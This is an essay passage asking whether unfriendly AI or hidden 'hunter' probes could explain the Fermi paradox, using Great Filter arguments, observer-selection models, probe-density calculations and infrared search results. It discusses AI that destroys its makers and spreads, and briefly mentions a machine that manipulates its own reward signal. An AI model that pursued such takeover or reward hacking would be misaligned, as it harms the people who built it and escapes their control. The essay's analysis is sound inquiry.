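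Others had made the point before him. In 2008 Bostrom still listed advanced AI among the things that might stop every civilisation at about our stage. But in November 2010 Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that we should expect a substantial chance of some disaster ahead, but "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The next day Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, published a post called *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*.

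*SIA says AI is no big threat* argues that a machine that spread out from our star and rearranged everything within reach would have passed the whole Great Filter, whatever happened to its builders. If anyone else had built such a machine close enough and early enough, our part of the universe would already look rearranged, and it apparently doesn't. A large AI explosion in our future would therefore mean that the entire filter lies in steps we have already passed.

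The self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, gives a possible world more weight the more observers like us it contains. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) uses it to argue that much of the filter lies ahead. Suppose that one planet in a billion ends up sending out visible settlers or machines. If the filter is early, perhaps one planet in a billion reaches our stage and all of those expand. If it is late, perhaps one in a thousand reaches our stage and one in a million of those expands. The late-filter world has a million times as many civilisations like ours, so the assumption multiplies its odds by a million. Together, the two arguments imply that something will probably stop us, but that it will not be a machine that spreads. Philosophers disagree about the assumption, partly because it favours crowded worlds before any astronomical evidence is considered.

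*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum post from about 2012, makes the same case without this assumption. UFAI means unfriendly AI, whose goals are bad for people. The post argues that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect a spreading AI to be the main danger, and vice versa. One commenter replied that researchers who worried about AI had always thought so, and that hostile AI makes the silent sky harder to explain. Gregory Lewis published a version of the post on his website in January 2015.

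Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, built Bayesian models of this conflict between the two dangers. He concluded that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more hopeful than convincing evidence for only one. This can happen if the evidence comes from a fallible method. Suppose our method either flags only real dangers or flags everything as dangerous. If it flags just one of the two dangers, that danger must be real. If it flags both, and they cannot both be real, then the method is useless and we return to our original estimates of the risks.

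### Machines that spread and machines that stop

A machine that destroys its makers may go on to spread from star to star, using whatever it finds. We should then be able to see it, so it cannot explain an empty sky. If it stops at home, the sky stays empty, but the machine is not spatially unbounded because people around other stars survive it. It is hard to see how one hostile machine could both answer the Fermi question and threaten a galaxy, unless it spread and stayed hidden while killing newcomers.

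Machines that destroy a civilisation might never spread beyond its solar system. One forum commenter mentioned machines whose goals need nothing from elsewhere, such as a machine that only manipulates its own reward signal. A machine might also kill its makers while it still depended on their power stations and chip factories, and then break down. A war between AI-controlled armies could destroy the machines along with the people.

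But a filter has to work almost every time. If machines had killed a million civilisations in our galaxy and only 1% of those machines had then spread, ten thousand waves of machines would have set out. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) credits David Brin with pointing out in 1983 that a single exception is enough to fill the galaxy.

It is also possible that nobody can build such machines. That would fully explain their absence, and they would pose no danger to the galaxy.

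### Garrett's proposal

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, has revived the idea that AI is the filter. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that AI improves much faster than spaceflight, so a civilisation will face superintelligence before it settles a second planet. He suggests that civilisations able to communicate by radio typically last only 100 to 200 years.

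He checks this figure against the Drake equation, which estimates how many such civilisations exist in the galaxy at one time. It multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form by the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise on them, and then by the average lifetime $L$ of a communicating civilisation. With 0.1 per year for the astronomical factors and an optimistic 0.1 for the others, the number is

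$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, one or two would exist at a time. Large radio telescopes see only a small part of the sky at once, so Garrett is not surprised that they have detected none.

Machines destroying civilisations could explain the lack of radio signals, but so could many other things. Garrett notes that biologists suggest the chances of life and intelligence arising are many orders of magnitude lower. If they are right, we would hear nothing even if AI were harmless.

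The missing machines are a much bigger problem for the proposal. Garrett's figures imply that a new civilisation appears in our galaxy about once a century, or 100 million over ten billion years if the rate stays constant. If one in a million had left machines that outlived it and spread, a hundred waves of machines would have set out across the galaxy. Even at a hundredth of the speed of light, nearly all of them would have finished crossing it by now.

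Garrett grants that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Since we see no civilisations that span many stars or whole galaxies, he concludes that the disaster must end machine civilisations too. This is circular, because the filter was supposed to explain the silence. He offers one mechanism that might destroy both people and machines, a nuclear war brought about by AI weapons. But he also describes a superintelligence that eliminates people because they use energy and space, perhaps with an engineered virus, and he gives no reason why it would then die out within a few centuries. The nuclear war would explain why we see no machines, but it would threaten only one planet. We ought to see a superintelligence that could threaten many more.

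*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar objection. It accepts that AI could destroy civilisations early, but argues that once a surviving civilisation has capable AI and automated industry in space, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least quiet probes or archives. A 2026 article by Popov traced the human urge to expand to a desire for prestige that rational machines would lack. The paper responds that whether expansion is rational depends on the goal, and that a machine built to preserve knowledge or reduce the risk of extinction would have good reason to send copies elsewhere. Popov's explanation works only if every machine in the galaxy has goals that make staying at home the better choice.

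### How much warning a fast machine would give

People who still think spreading machines could explain the silence usually argue that the machines move so fast that we would have little warning. The first light from an outbreak would reach us $D/v - D/c$ before machines that travel a distance $D$ at speed $v$, the same warning a radio message would give. For an outbreak 10,000 light-years away, the warning is 10,000 years at 0.5c, but only 101 years at 0.99c and 10 years at 0.999c. Astronomers have surveyed the whole sky in infrared light only since 1983. Machines could be on their way from the other side of the galaxy at 0.99c, and light from the outbreak might not have reached us yet. These warning times are upper limits, because the first stages of an outbreak may be too faint to notice.

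Machines that stop to copy themselves give their targets a longer warning. If they fly at 0.99c in hops of 10 light-years and pause for 100 years after each hop, they reach a target 10,000 light-years away about 100,000 years after the light from their launch. The warning is short only if the machines fly straight to each target, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design.

The warning time also grows with distance. At 0.99c, machines from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would arrive about 25,000 years after the first light from their outbreak. From 100 million light-years away, the delay would be about a million years. Fast machines from our own galaxy could easily reach a young civilisation before it noticed them, but machines from distant galaxies could do so only if they travelled extremely close to the speed of light.

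### Only unreached planets have observers

A civilisation cannot evolve on a planet that machines have already taken apart, so any civilisation that looks at the sky must live somewhere the machines have not reached. It can see the regions they have filled if they spread slowly, but it probably sees nothing if they spread at close to the speed of light, because the machines usually arrive soon after the first light from those regions.

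Let $m$ be the number of outbreaks that we would expect to have happened early enough and near enough for their light to reach us. In any given time, machines travelling at speed $v$ cover a distance $v/c$ times as great as light does, and a volume $(v/c)^3$ times as great. That is also the share of the $m$ outbreaks from which machines would have reached us by now. The ratio holds in an expanding universe too, as long as the machines keep the same speed relative to the galaxies they pass. If outbreaks are independent, the chance that we are still here is

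$$e^{-m(v/c)^3}$$

and the chance that we see an empty sky, given that we are still here, is

$$e^{-m(1-(v/c)^3)}$$

The table takes $m$ to be 10 and assumes that we would notice any outbreak whose light had reached us.

| Speed of the machines | Outbreaks from which machines have arrived | Chance we are still here | Chance of an empty sky if we are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.1% | 99% | 0.005% |
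| 0.5c | 12.5% | 29% | 0.016% |
| 0.99c | 97% | 0.006% | 74% |
| 0.999c | 99.7% | 0.005% | 97% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about 0.005% in every row, so it is equally unlikely at any speed that we would exist and see no aliens or machines. Faster machines make it less likely that we would exist, but more likely that we would see nothing if we did. The silence is therefore quite compatible with fast machines if we take our existence for granted, but not if we count it as evidence. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argued over this point, and one of them pointed out that colonisation would have prevented our observations just as surely as visible aliens would.

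The same thread contains a better objection to fast machines. If they were common, most civilisations that see an empty sky should have lived much earlier than we do. In a universe that did not expand, $m$ would grow with the fourth power of time, because the volume from which outbreaks can reach us grows with the cube while more outbreaks keep happening. Halfway through the period in which outbreaks were possible, $m$ would have been about 0.6 instead of 10. With machines at 0.99c, a given place would then have had a 55% chance of being untouched, compared with 0.006% now.

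In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and three colleagues used a model based on observer selection to explain why we appeared so early. Small stars will shine for trillions of years, and they argued that civilisations could arise around them throughout that time, which makes ours early. In their model, expanding civilisations appear at random places and all spread at the same speed. They visibly change the space they fill and prevent new civilisations from arising there. A civilisation like ours therefore has to appear before the space around it fills up, which makes our early date unsurprising.

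If civilisations are expanding through the universe, the empty sky suggests that they expand fast, since we would probably see the regions they had filled if they were slow. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Their model is the same whether these civilisations are biological, brought machines with them or died when their machines took over.

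The model depends on how the rate of new civilisations changes over time. Hanson and his colleagues assumed that it rises as a power of time, as expected if evolution has to pass several very improbable steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reports that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged this account of evolution in 2025. The argument also assumes that filled regions contain no observers who count as being like us. If machines filled them with thinking beings, we would have to explain why we are not among them.

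*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post from 2023, presents an extreme form of the observer-selection argument. If machines could travel faster than light, the first outbreak anywhere could destroy everything before a second civilisation arose. Every civilisation would then be the first in its universe, see an empty sky and go on to release the machines itself. The post concedes that faster-than-light travel may be impossible, and without it, later civilisations could arise and see earlier outbreaks.

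### Machines from other galaxies

The absence of machines is harder to explain if they can also travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. If machines could come only from our own galaxy, we could explain their absence by supposing that nobody in it had ever released any. With a million galaxies in range, we have to suppose that no machines released in any of them have reached us, so the limit on how common outbreaks can be is about a million times stricter.

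Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended this to the whole universe with a deliberately simple model. Each galaxy has the same small chance $\lambda$ of producing an outbreak in any given period. The machines spread in all directions at a constant speed, and any galaxy they reach permanently stops producing observers. The fraction of galaxies they have filled is

$$f = 1 - e^{-k\lambda}$$

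where $k$ depends on the speed of the machines, the number of galaxies per unit volume and the time available. If the universe did not expand, $k$ would be close to $\frac{\pi}{3}nv^3T^4$ for $n$ galaxies per unit volume and machines that have been possible for a time $T$. Kipping's full calculation includes cosmic expansion.

Kipping gives two dates for the earliest possible outbreak. The more cautious is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the first known rocky planets to form and 4.5 billion for life to develop as it did on Earth. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which leaves out the time for planets to form.

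| Speed of the machines | Earliest outbreak (after the Big Bang) | Galaxies per outbreak when half the universe is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 million |
| Almost c | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion |

At about a hundred billion stars per galaxy, the last row amounts to one outbreak for every hundred billion billion stars. The empty fraction of the universe falls exponentially as outbreaks increase, so ten times as many outbreaks as it takes to fill half the universe would fill 99.9% of it.

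These results assume that the machines never fail, turn back or leave a gap. Even so, they do not contradict our existence, because someone could always live in the remaining 0.1%. Kipping therefore turns to the self-indication assumption. If civilisations like ours arise in proportion to $\lambda$ and survive in the unfilled fraction $1-f$, their number is proportional to

$$\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$$

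which is greatest when $k\lambda = 1$. About 63% of the universe would then be full of machines. Kipping regards this as tacit support for the idea that they exist. The assumption favours a crowded universe, we see a silent one, and machines that suppress observers are one way to reconcile the two, though not the only one.

*SIA says AI is no big threat* starts from the same assumption and arrives at nearly the opposite conclusion. The disagreement comes from what each argument counts as evidence. Kipping conditions only on our being in a region that the machines have not reached, and does not assume that filled regions look unusual. If they do, then we also have to explain why we see none. That requires no outbreak anywhere whose light has reached us, so the expression becomes

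$$\lambda e^{-k\lambda/(v/c)^3}$$

The most favoured fraction is now $1-e^{-(v/c)^3}$, which is 62% for machines at 0.99c, 12% at 0.5c and 0.1% at 0.1c. The self-indication assumption therefore supports a universe full of machines only if they are very fast or very hard to see.

Kipping also argues that the rate of outbreaks, which has to be around $10^{-20}$ per star per billion years, is suspiciously small. He compares it with the cosmological constant, which controls the accelerating expansion of the universe and is far smaller than physicists would expect. But a rate this low would not be surprising if an outbreak required many unlikely steps. Nine steps with a 1% chance each would already give $10^{-18}$.

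### What telescopes have looked for

Machines that run on starlight must eventually release its energy as heat. Anything near room temperature glows most brightly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, so a galaxy full of such machines would be dim in visible light and bright in the infrared.

The largest search I know of for civilisations that use much of their galaxy's starlight is *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015). It used data from NASA's WISE infrared telescope on about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in infrared to allow for more than half, but dust warmed by young stars glows in the same way. Also in 2015, Garrett compared the infrared and radio brightness of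 93 of the reddest galaxies from the search. The two rise together in galaxies that are forming stars, and by this test nearly all 93 looked natural.

Zackrisson and colleagues, in *Extragalactic SETI* (2015), looked for missing starlight. Spiral galaxies that rotate faster are normally brighter, so if machines had covered most of a galaxy's stars to collect their light, it would look too dim for its rotation speed. They examined 1,359 galaxies and found no strong candidates. They tentatively concluded that machines have done this in at most 0.3% of nearby spiral galaxies.

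In 2024 Garrett still described civilisations on this scale as exceedingly rare or non-existent. If the 100,000 galaxies were independent tests, finding none that convert more than 85% of their starlight would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 do. The galaxies are not fully independent, because machines that spread between them would fill whole neighbourhoods. The search would also miss machines that used only a tenth of their galaxy's starlight.

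The searches are good evidence against slow machines that use most of the starlight nearby, but observer selection makes them much weaker evidence against fast ones. If machines had filled a galaxy 100 million light-years away and then headed for us at 0.99c, we could have seen the change for at most a million years before they arrived. At 0.1c, we could have seen it for 900 million years.

### What the silence is worth

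If civilisations are either rare, common but quiet, or common but replaced by visible machines, we might give each possibility a probability of one third before looking at the sky. The quiet civilisations might stay at home, destroy themselves in a war, or be killed by machines that then break down.

If civilisations are rare, we are almost certain to see an empty sky. If they are common but quiet, we can put the chance at 90%, since we might have noticed one of them. If visible, fairly slow machines replace them, we can put it at 1%. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of an empty sky in that case, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the three cases start out equally likely, rare civilisations end up at 1/1.91, or 52%, quiet ones at 47% and visible machines at 0.5%.

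The implications for our own machines also depend on the chance that they would replace us and spread. We assume this chance is 20% if civilisations are rare, 0.1% if they are common but quiet, and 90% if machines usually replace them. The table also shows the result for machines that spread at 0.99c, using the 74% chance of an empty sky calculated above. It also shows the result under the self-indication assumption, if there are a thousand times as many observers like us when civilisations are common.

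| | Rare | Common but quiet | Replaced by visible machines | Ours would spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 33% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Empty sky, slow machines | 52% | 47% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Empty sky, machines at 0.99c | 38% | 34% | 28% | 33% |
| Empty sky, slow machines, self-indication | 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Silence is strong evidence against many slow, visible machines in our past, whichever way we treat observers. The implied chance that our own machines would spread ranges from 1% to 33% across the cases, although the silence is the same in each. Nearly all of the 11% in the second row comes from the possibility that civilisations are rare. If they are, nobody else has tested whether such machines spread, and the chance that ours would stays at 20% however long we look. Someone who starts 90% confident that civilisations are rare, with 5% for each alternative, would lower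 their estimate only from 22.5% to 19%.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the silence as a reason not to worry about AI that consumes resources without limit. The argument assumes that we are not unique. The absence of spreading machines is reassuring if civilisations are common, but the paper overlooks that we cannot tell from the sky whether they are.

Even then, the empty sky is reassuring only about machines that spread. The quiet civilisations in the example include any whose machines killed them and later broke down. If civilisations usually ended this way, the sky would still be empty, and the chance that our own machines would kill us could be very high.

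## Could hidden machines be keeping the galaxy silent?

Deadly probes could fill the galaxy and still let it seem silent if they stayed hidden and killed each new civilisation before it became conspicuous. David Brin, a space scientist and science fiction writer, discussed this possibility in *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), which catalogues explanations for the absence of aliens, and found it unusually hard to fault.

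### Brin's argument

In Brin's scenario, many civilisations send out friendly self-replicating probes. One in every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 is xenophobic and arms its probes with powerful bombs and programs them to home in on any unfamiliar artificial radio signal. Brin says this "need only happen once" (quoted in Felton, 2022, *The Berserker Hypothesis*). The armed probes spread everywhere, and every later civilisation dies soon after discovering radio. This would explain why we hear no signals and why nobody has settled on Earth. It would also explain how life here survived for billions of years, since nothing on Earth transmitted until recently.

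Brin judged explanations for the silence partly by two rules. The first, non-exclusiveness, holds that civilisations will differ unless something forces them to be alike. An explanation in which every civilisation chooses to stay at home breaks this rule, but one in which a single violent civilisation silences the rest does not. The second, quasi-equilibrium, holds that the galaxy should look much the same over long periods. The idea that aliens have not arrived yet breaks this rule because it places us in a brief and unusual period before their arrival. Deadly probes fit the rule because a galaxy full of them could stay the same for billions of years.

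According to Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin found only two hypotheses, deadly probes and ecological holocaust, "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity". In an ecological holocaust, settlers ruin the planets they occupy and die out behind the expanding frontier, leaving worlds that need tens of millions of years to produce another intelligent species. Brin's rules therefore don't single out deadly probes, since this explanation doesn't need them. The rules also test only whether an explanation fits, and one that fits can still be very unlikely.

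Ellery offers a reason why a sane civilisation might build such probes, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two civilisations know nothing about each other, and each can attack or hold back. Attacking first is better if the other side is going to attack, and it still removes a possible future threat if the other side is going to hold back. Attack is therefore the better choice in either case, provided that the two meet only once. The argument fails if an attack might not succeed and would reveal where the attacker lives, because holding back could then be safer.

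### Four conditions for a silent galaxy

Brin assumed that the silence would last once the deadly probes had spread. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) applied game theory to his scenario in *Hunters in the dark*, a poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting. "Hunters" is a convenient name for the deadly probes because it distinguishes them from the probes that a new civilisation might launch.

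The hunters have to meet four conditions:

- They must cause the silence, by stopping other civilisations before they become visible across the galaxy.
- They must allow our existence, so they cannot sterilise every planet with life on it.
- They must stay invisible to us.
- A newcomer must be unable to overthrow them.

These conditions are hard to meet together. A large and active force would be best at stopping newcomers, but it would also be easier to see. Waiting for a clear sign of technology allows civilisations like ours to exist, but it also gives them time to prepare. The fourth condition is especially hard to meet because a newcomer's probes can replicate too. If even one escapes and copies itself somewhere unwatched, it might return with a force large enough to defeat the hunters.

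### How many hunters it would take

Suppose the hunters lie scattered at random, with an average of $\rho$ per unit volume. A sphere of radius $r$ then contains $\frac{4\pi}{3}\rho r^3$ of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is $e^{-\frac{4\pi}{3}\rho r^3}$. A newcomer's probe could give itself away while it is under construction, when it launches and when it brakes at its destination. Let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the distances from which a hunter would notice each of these. If the three places are independent, the chance that a probe gets through unnoticed is

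$$e^{-\frac{4\pi}{3}\rho\,(r_1^3+r_2^3+r_3^3)}$$

A newcomer that launches $N$ probes can expect $N$ times this number to get through. The hunters need that to be less than one. Taking logarithms gives the density they need:

$$\rho > \frac{3}{4\pi}\,\frac{\ln N}{r_1^3+r_2^3+r_3^3}$$

Launching more probes helps the newcomer very little, because only the logarithm of $N$ matters. Suppose $N$ is 4 billion, roughly the number of galaxies the fastest probes in "Eternity in Six Hours" could reach. Its natural logarithm is about 22. A range of 50 astronomical units (AU), or 50 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, covers all the planets and Pluto. If all three ranges are that long, the hunters need about 7 machines per planetary system. If the ranges are one parsec, or 3.26 light-years, they need 1.8 machines per cubic parsec.

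The hunters with the longer range would have to be more numerous. Near the Sun there is about one star in every ten cubic parsecs, so 1.8 hunters per cubic parsec is about 18 per star. Most of them would be in the empty space between stars, and seven per system would still be enough if the hunters stayed close to stars. A longer range reduces the number needed only when it covers many stars. At ten parsecs, one hunter for every 57 stars would be enough.

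Seven machines per system would be very easy to hide. Even at 500 tonnes each, like Freitas's replicator, they would weigh 3,500 tonnes together, while our asteroid belt weighs more than two billion billion tonnes. Seven is the minimum, because the newcomer could still expect one probe to get through. With ten hunters per system, the expected number of probes getting through would fall to about 1/2,700.

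However, a newcomer would probably build and launch its probes in one system, so it could do both undetected if that system had no hunters. If hunters were scattered at random, with an average of about seven per system, roughly one system in 1,600 would have none. A newcomer there could launch all 4 billion probes unnoticed, and about 2.5 million of them would reach other systems without hunters. With an average of 22 hunters per system, only about one of the 4 billion destinations would have none. Hunters could avoid such gaps by coordinating to send a fixed number to every system, though they would have to replace any that broke down.

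The calculation also assumes that a hunter which notices a probe can always stop it. If stopping a launch uses up a hunter, the newcomer can overwhelm a small force by launching many probes at once. To stop 4 billion launches spread evenly over 63,000 systems, the hunters would then need about 63,000 machines in each system. At 500 tonnes apiece, these would have the combined mass of an asteroid about 300 metres wide, so they could still hide. But a newcomer that launched all its probes from one system would overwhelm the hunters there.

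### When two kinds of hunter meet

Brin's rule of non-exclusiveness creates a problem for his hypothesis. If civilisations are common and a few build deadly probes, more than one kind may exist in the galaxy. Each would treat the other as a threat, and the contest could push both towards using all available resources.

Suppose each side keeps seven machines in a system. If one side secretly builds 70, it will probably win the next fight, so the other has a reason to build 700 first. A side that holds back risks extinction. The race stops only when they run out of material for machines, and by then both sides should be visible from their waste heat. The contest therefore breaks the third condition, even if neither side wanted to be seen.

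Hunters could soon multiply enough to be visible. At the copying rate of Freitas's design, seven of them could use up our asteroid belt in about 25,000 years. Two kinds of hunter could perhaps keep the peace if each reliably noticed the other's growth and attacked early. That would be difficult, because both have designs that make them hard to notice.

Hanson objects that some silent killers would eventually switch to rapid growth and overrun the rest. His objection applies even if there is only one kind of killer. On Overcoming Bias, he conceded that the first builders might not think of programming their machines to make the switch, but he thought that oversight could add only a little to a filter.

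With seven hidden hunters around each of a hundred billion stars, the galaxy would hold 700 billion machines that could switch to growth. To keep the expected number of successful switches below one in a billion years, each hunter's chance of switching successfully would have to be less than about one in 10²¹ per year. A long checksum could make accidental changes to the instructions that rare, but it would not stop an intelligent hunter from deciding that growth was the best way to carry out its orders.

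The hunters might also police one another, attacking any group that starts to grow as they would a newcomer. But that group would know what the other hunters look for and perhaps where they are, so it would have a better chance than an ordinary newcomer. Builders who wanted a lasting silence would do best to make hunters too simple to consider switching from hunting to growth. That would answer Hanson's objection, but simple machines might lose to a newcomer with better technology.

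### What if the newcomer has better technology?

The density formula works best for hunters at least as capable as the newcomer. If a hunter won only one encounter in ten, the same result would take about 74 hunters per system instead of seven. If the newcomer always won, no number of scattered hunters would be enough.

The hunters could have a lead of billions of years, but only if they kept improving. A fixed design would protect them from dangerous mutations but leave them with the weapons and sensors of the civilisation that built them. A newcomer could study the first hunter it captured and prepare for the rest. Hunters that redesigned themselves might stay ahead but would risk changing their goal and switching to rapid growth.

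Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, doubts that alien exterminators could be the Great Filter, because a superintelligent civilisation should be able to detect and neutralise them. This is a good argument against exterminators that arrive after a civilisation becomes superintelligent, but any that strike earlier would meet civilisations much like ours, with no defences in space and no superintelligent machines to design any.

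A commenter on Hanson's post argued that a hunter has to approach something important before it can do any damage, and that an alert civilisation would station defences there. If the hunter stops nearby to build copies of itself, the extra heat reveals it. The defenders could then focus on delaying it, since they could usually rebuild faster than its reinforcements could arrive. This argument assumes that the defenders already have a large industry in space, so it applies only to newcomers that the hunters have left alone for a long time.

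Hidden machines may have little time to stop a civilisation, since the plan in "Eternity in Six Hours" takes only 31 years to build a Dyson swarm. A few machines might destroy the first mines on Mercury, but they would have very little chance against a civilisation that could direct a star's power at them.

### Attacking before the first launch

Whether the hunters can afford to wait depends on how soon civilisations launch their first interstellar probes. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them launch within 200 years of becoming detectable, and that the logarithm of the time taken follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, $\sigma$, of 0.25, which means that about two-thirds of civilisations take between 156 and 257 years. If the hunters attack $t$ years after a civilisation becomes detectable, the share that has already launched is

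$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/200)}{0.25}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. For an attack after 100 years, $x$ is about −2.77 and $p$ is about 0.28%. The hunters catch more than 99.7% of civilisations in time, yet over a long period this isn't enough. If 1,000 civilisations arise, the chance that at least one escapes is $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, or 94%.

| Attack after | Civilisations that have already launched | Chance that at least one of 1,000 has |
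|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 in 68 million | 0.0015% |
| 75 years | 1 in 23,000 | 4% |
| 100 years | 1 in 360 | 94% |
| 150 years | 1 in 8 | almost 100% |

The hunters would have to attack within about 69 years to keep the chance of an escape below 1% for 1,000 civilisations, and within 49 years for a million. With so many civilisations, even a delay that would hardly matter for a single one could let one escape and end the silence.

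Nobody knows how long civilisations take to launch interstellar probes, since none that we know of has done so. The result depends heavily on the assumed spread in these times, because only the fastest civilisations escape. With an attack after 100 years and $\sigma$ reduced to 0.15, only about one civilisation in 520,000 launches in time, and the chance that any of 1,000 escapes falls to 0.2%. With $\sigma$ raised to 0.5, 8% launch in time, and at least one of the 1,000 is practically certain to escape. A civilisation that launches in time might still fail to overthrow the hunters, because it could lose to them at its probes' destinations.

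Our own survival rules out some versions of the hypothesis. People have been broadcasting by radio for about a century. A hunter within 50 AU of the Sun would have received those signals within hours, and we are well past the 69 years in the example. Either no such hunters are here, or radio alone does not trigger them. If building interstellar probes is the trigger, we have not reached it yet.

The galaxy need not fill with radio signals while the hunters wait for that trigger. If they attacked after 200 years, Garrett's optimistic figures for life and technology imply that only about two civilisations would be transmitting at any time, and we could easily have missed them. But the hunters would then have to destroy probe-building civilisations at very short notice, while those civilisations were becoming much harder to destroy.

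### How far a hunter can see and strike

A hunter with a range of many light-years could watch more than one system, but noticing a newcomer is useful only if the hunter can attack in time. If it is at a distance $D$ and its weapon travels at speed $v$, the attack arrives

$$\frac{D}{c}+\frac{D}{v}$$

years after the newcomer becomes detectable. To strike within 69 years, a machine that flies at 0.1c would have to start within about 6 light-years of its target. One that flies at 0.5c could start up to 23 light-years away, and a laser could fire from about 34. A laser powerful enough for that, such as the star-powered one in Stross's scenario, would need a huge array of collectors that we could probably see.

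Ellery cites calculations by the engineer Robert Zubrin of how far away starships could be detected. X-rays from a fusion engine would be detectable from about one light-year, and visible light from an antimatter engine from about 100 light-years, if the exhaust pointed at the observer. A ship braking with a magnetic sail would give off radio waves detectable from about 1,000 light-years. The result of the density formula therefore depends heavily on the newcomer's engines. If the hunters could detect braking from 1,000 light-years away, they would need only about 22 machines within that distance of each destination. But the nearest machine might take thousands of years to get there, and by then the newcomer could have filled the system with copies of itself.

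The hunters' own engines would be just as visible, although we would rarely be close enough to an attack to see them. If a new civilisation arose in the galaxy every century, as Garrett's figures imply, and the hunters destroyed each one, an attack would occur within 1,000 light-years of us about once every 250,000 years. People have had radio telescopes for less than a century, so we would almost certainly have missed an attack that lasted a few years.

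### If there was nobody to kill

If intelligence is so rare that we are alone in the galaxy, hidden hunters can't explain the silence, because there would have been no other civilisations to build them or be killed by them.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which Slate Star Codex discusses, Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the usual estimates make the silence seem stranger than it is. These estimates put one best guess for each factor into the Drake equation and often predict many civilisations. But some factors are so uncertain that a single guess is misleading. Suppose our galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and the chance of intelligence arising on each is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in 10²⁰. The two possibilities average 5 million civilisations, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone.

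We would expect to see an empty sky whether intelligence is rare or hunters are perfectly hidden, so seeing one doesn't favour either explanation. Someone who thought rarity 100 times as likely before looking should still think so afterwards. The hunter hypothesis requires at least one earlier civilisation, machines that spread everywhere and keep working for billions of years, and a silence that no rival, rebel or newcomer ever breaks. Rarity requires only one very improbable step on the way to intelligence. I think this is a strong reason to prefer rarity, although we have no way to measure how improbable that step is.

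The self-indication assumption could reverse that preference. Hunters that wait until a civilisation uses radio or builds probes let many civilisations reach our stage. If a galaxy with hunters had a thousand times as many civilisations like ours as one where civilisations are rare, the assumption would change odds of 100 to 1 in favour of rarity into odds of 10 to 1 in favour of hunters. It would equally support any other explanation that allows as many quiet civilisations, so it gives no special reason to believe in hunters.

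### Looking for probes in the solar system

Most explanations for the silence concern distant places, but if hunters are in every planetary system, some should be in ours. Ellery calls the search for traces of alien technology in the solar system a much-neglected field. Freitas had already argued in *The Case for Interstellar Probes* (1983) that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence should include a search for probes.

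According to Centauri Dreams, Freitas made a series of visual observations of the Lagrange points in the early 1980s, looking for alien probes, and found none. At these points, the gravity of two larger bodies allows a small object to keep pace with them, so a probe could stay near the Earth and Moon with little fuel. A probe there might still be observing us and reporting home, or it might have stopped working long ago.

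Those observations covered a very small part of the solar system. A modest telescope with a good camera can detect a dark object ten metres wide near the Moon's orbit. At 40 AU, the same object would be tens of millions of times too faint even for a large survey telescope such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. An object that reflected a tenth of the sunlight reaching it would have to be about 80 kilometres wide to be detected at that distance. In the asteroid belt, it would have to be about 240 metres wide, and astronomers would still need a reason to suspect that it was not an ordinary rock.

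Forgan accepts that a probe could be in the outer solar system undetected, but notes that the number of possible hiding places keeps shrinking. His simulations also suggest that the number of probes in a system could rise and fall over millions of years. A search lasting a few decades would cover only a moment of that history, so finding no probes now would not show that none had ever been here.

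In *Xenology*, Brin wrote that asteroids might hold the remains of earlier visitors, perhaps even whole cities. He suggested looking for them as the final test of the idea that alien settlers once occupied Earth and helped to cause the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, though he ranked this idea near the bottom of his list of possibilities. Erosion and the movement of continents could have erased the settlements on Earth, but remains on asteroids would be much better preserved.

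Ellery (2025) doubts that we could recognise mining on an asteroid. A self-replicating probe would have to use simple processes and common materials, and the results could look much like those of natural processes. He thinks the Moon is a better place to look, because it would make an ideal base for manufacturing. The probe he describes would build nuclear reactors there based on Magnox, an early British type.

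Those reactors could leave a distinctive chemical record. Inside a reactor, thorium-232 absorbs neutrons and turns into uranium-233, which then splits into lighter elements. The waste eventually contains neodymium-144 and barium-137. Ellery proposes measuring the ratio of thorium-232 to each of these, which should differ between reactor waste and ordinary lunar rock. Barium-137 is stable, and the other two decay so slowly that the record could last for billions of years. Physicists used isotopes in this way on Earth in 1972, when unusual uranium from Oklo in Gabon led them to the remains of a natural nuclear reactor that had operated about two billion years earlier.

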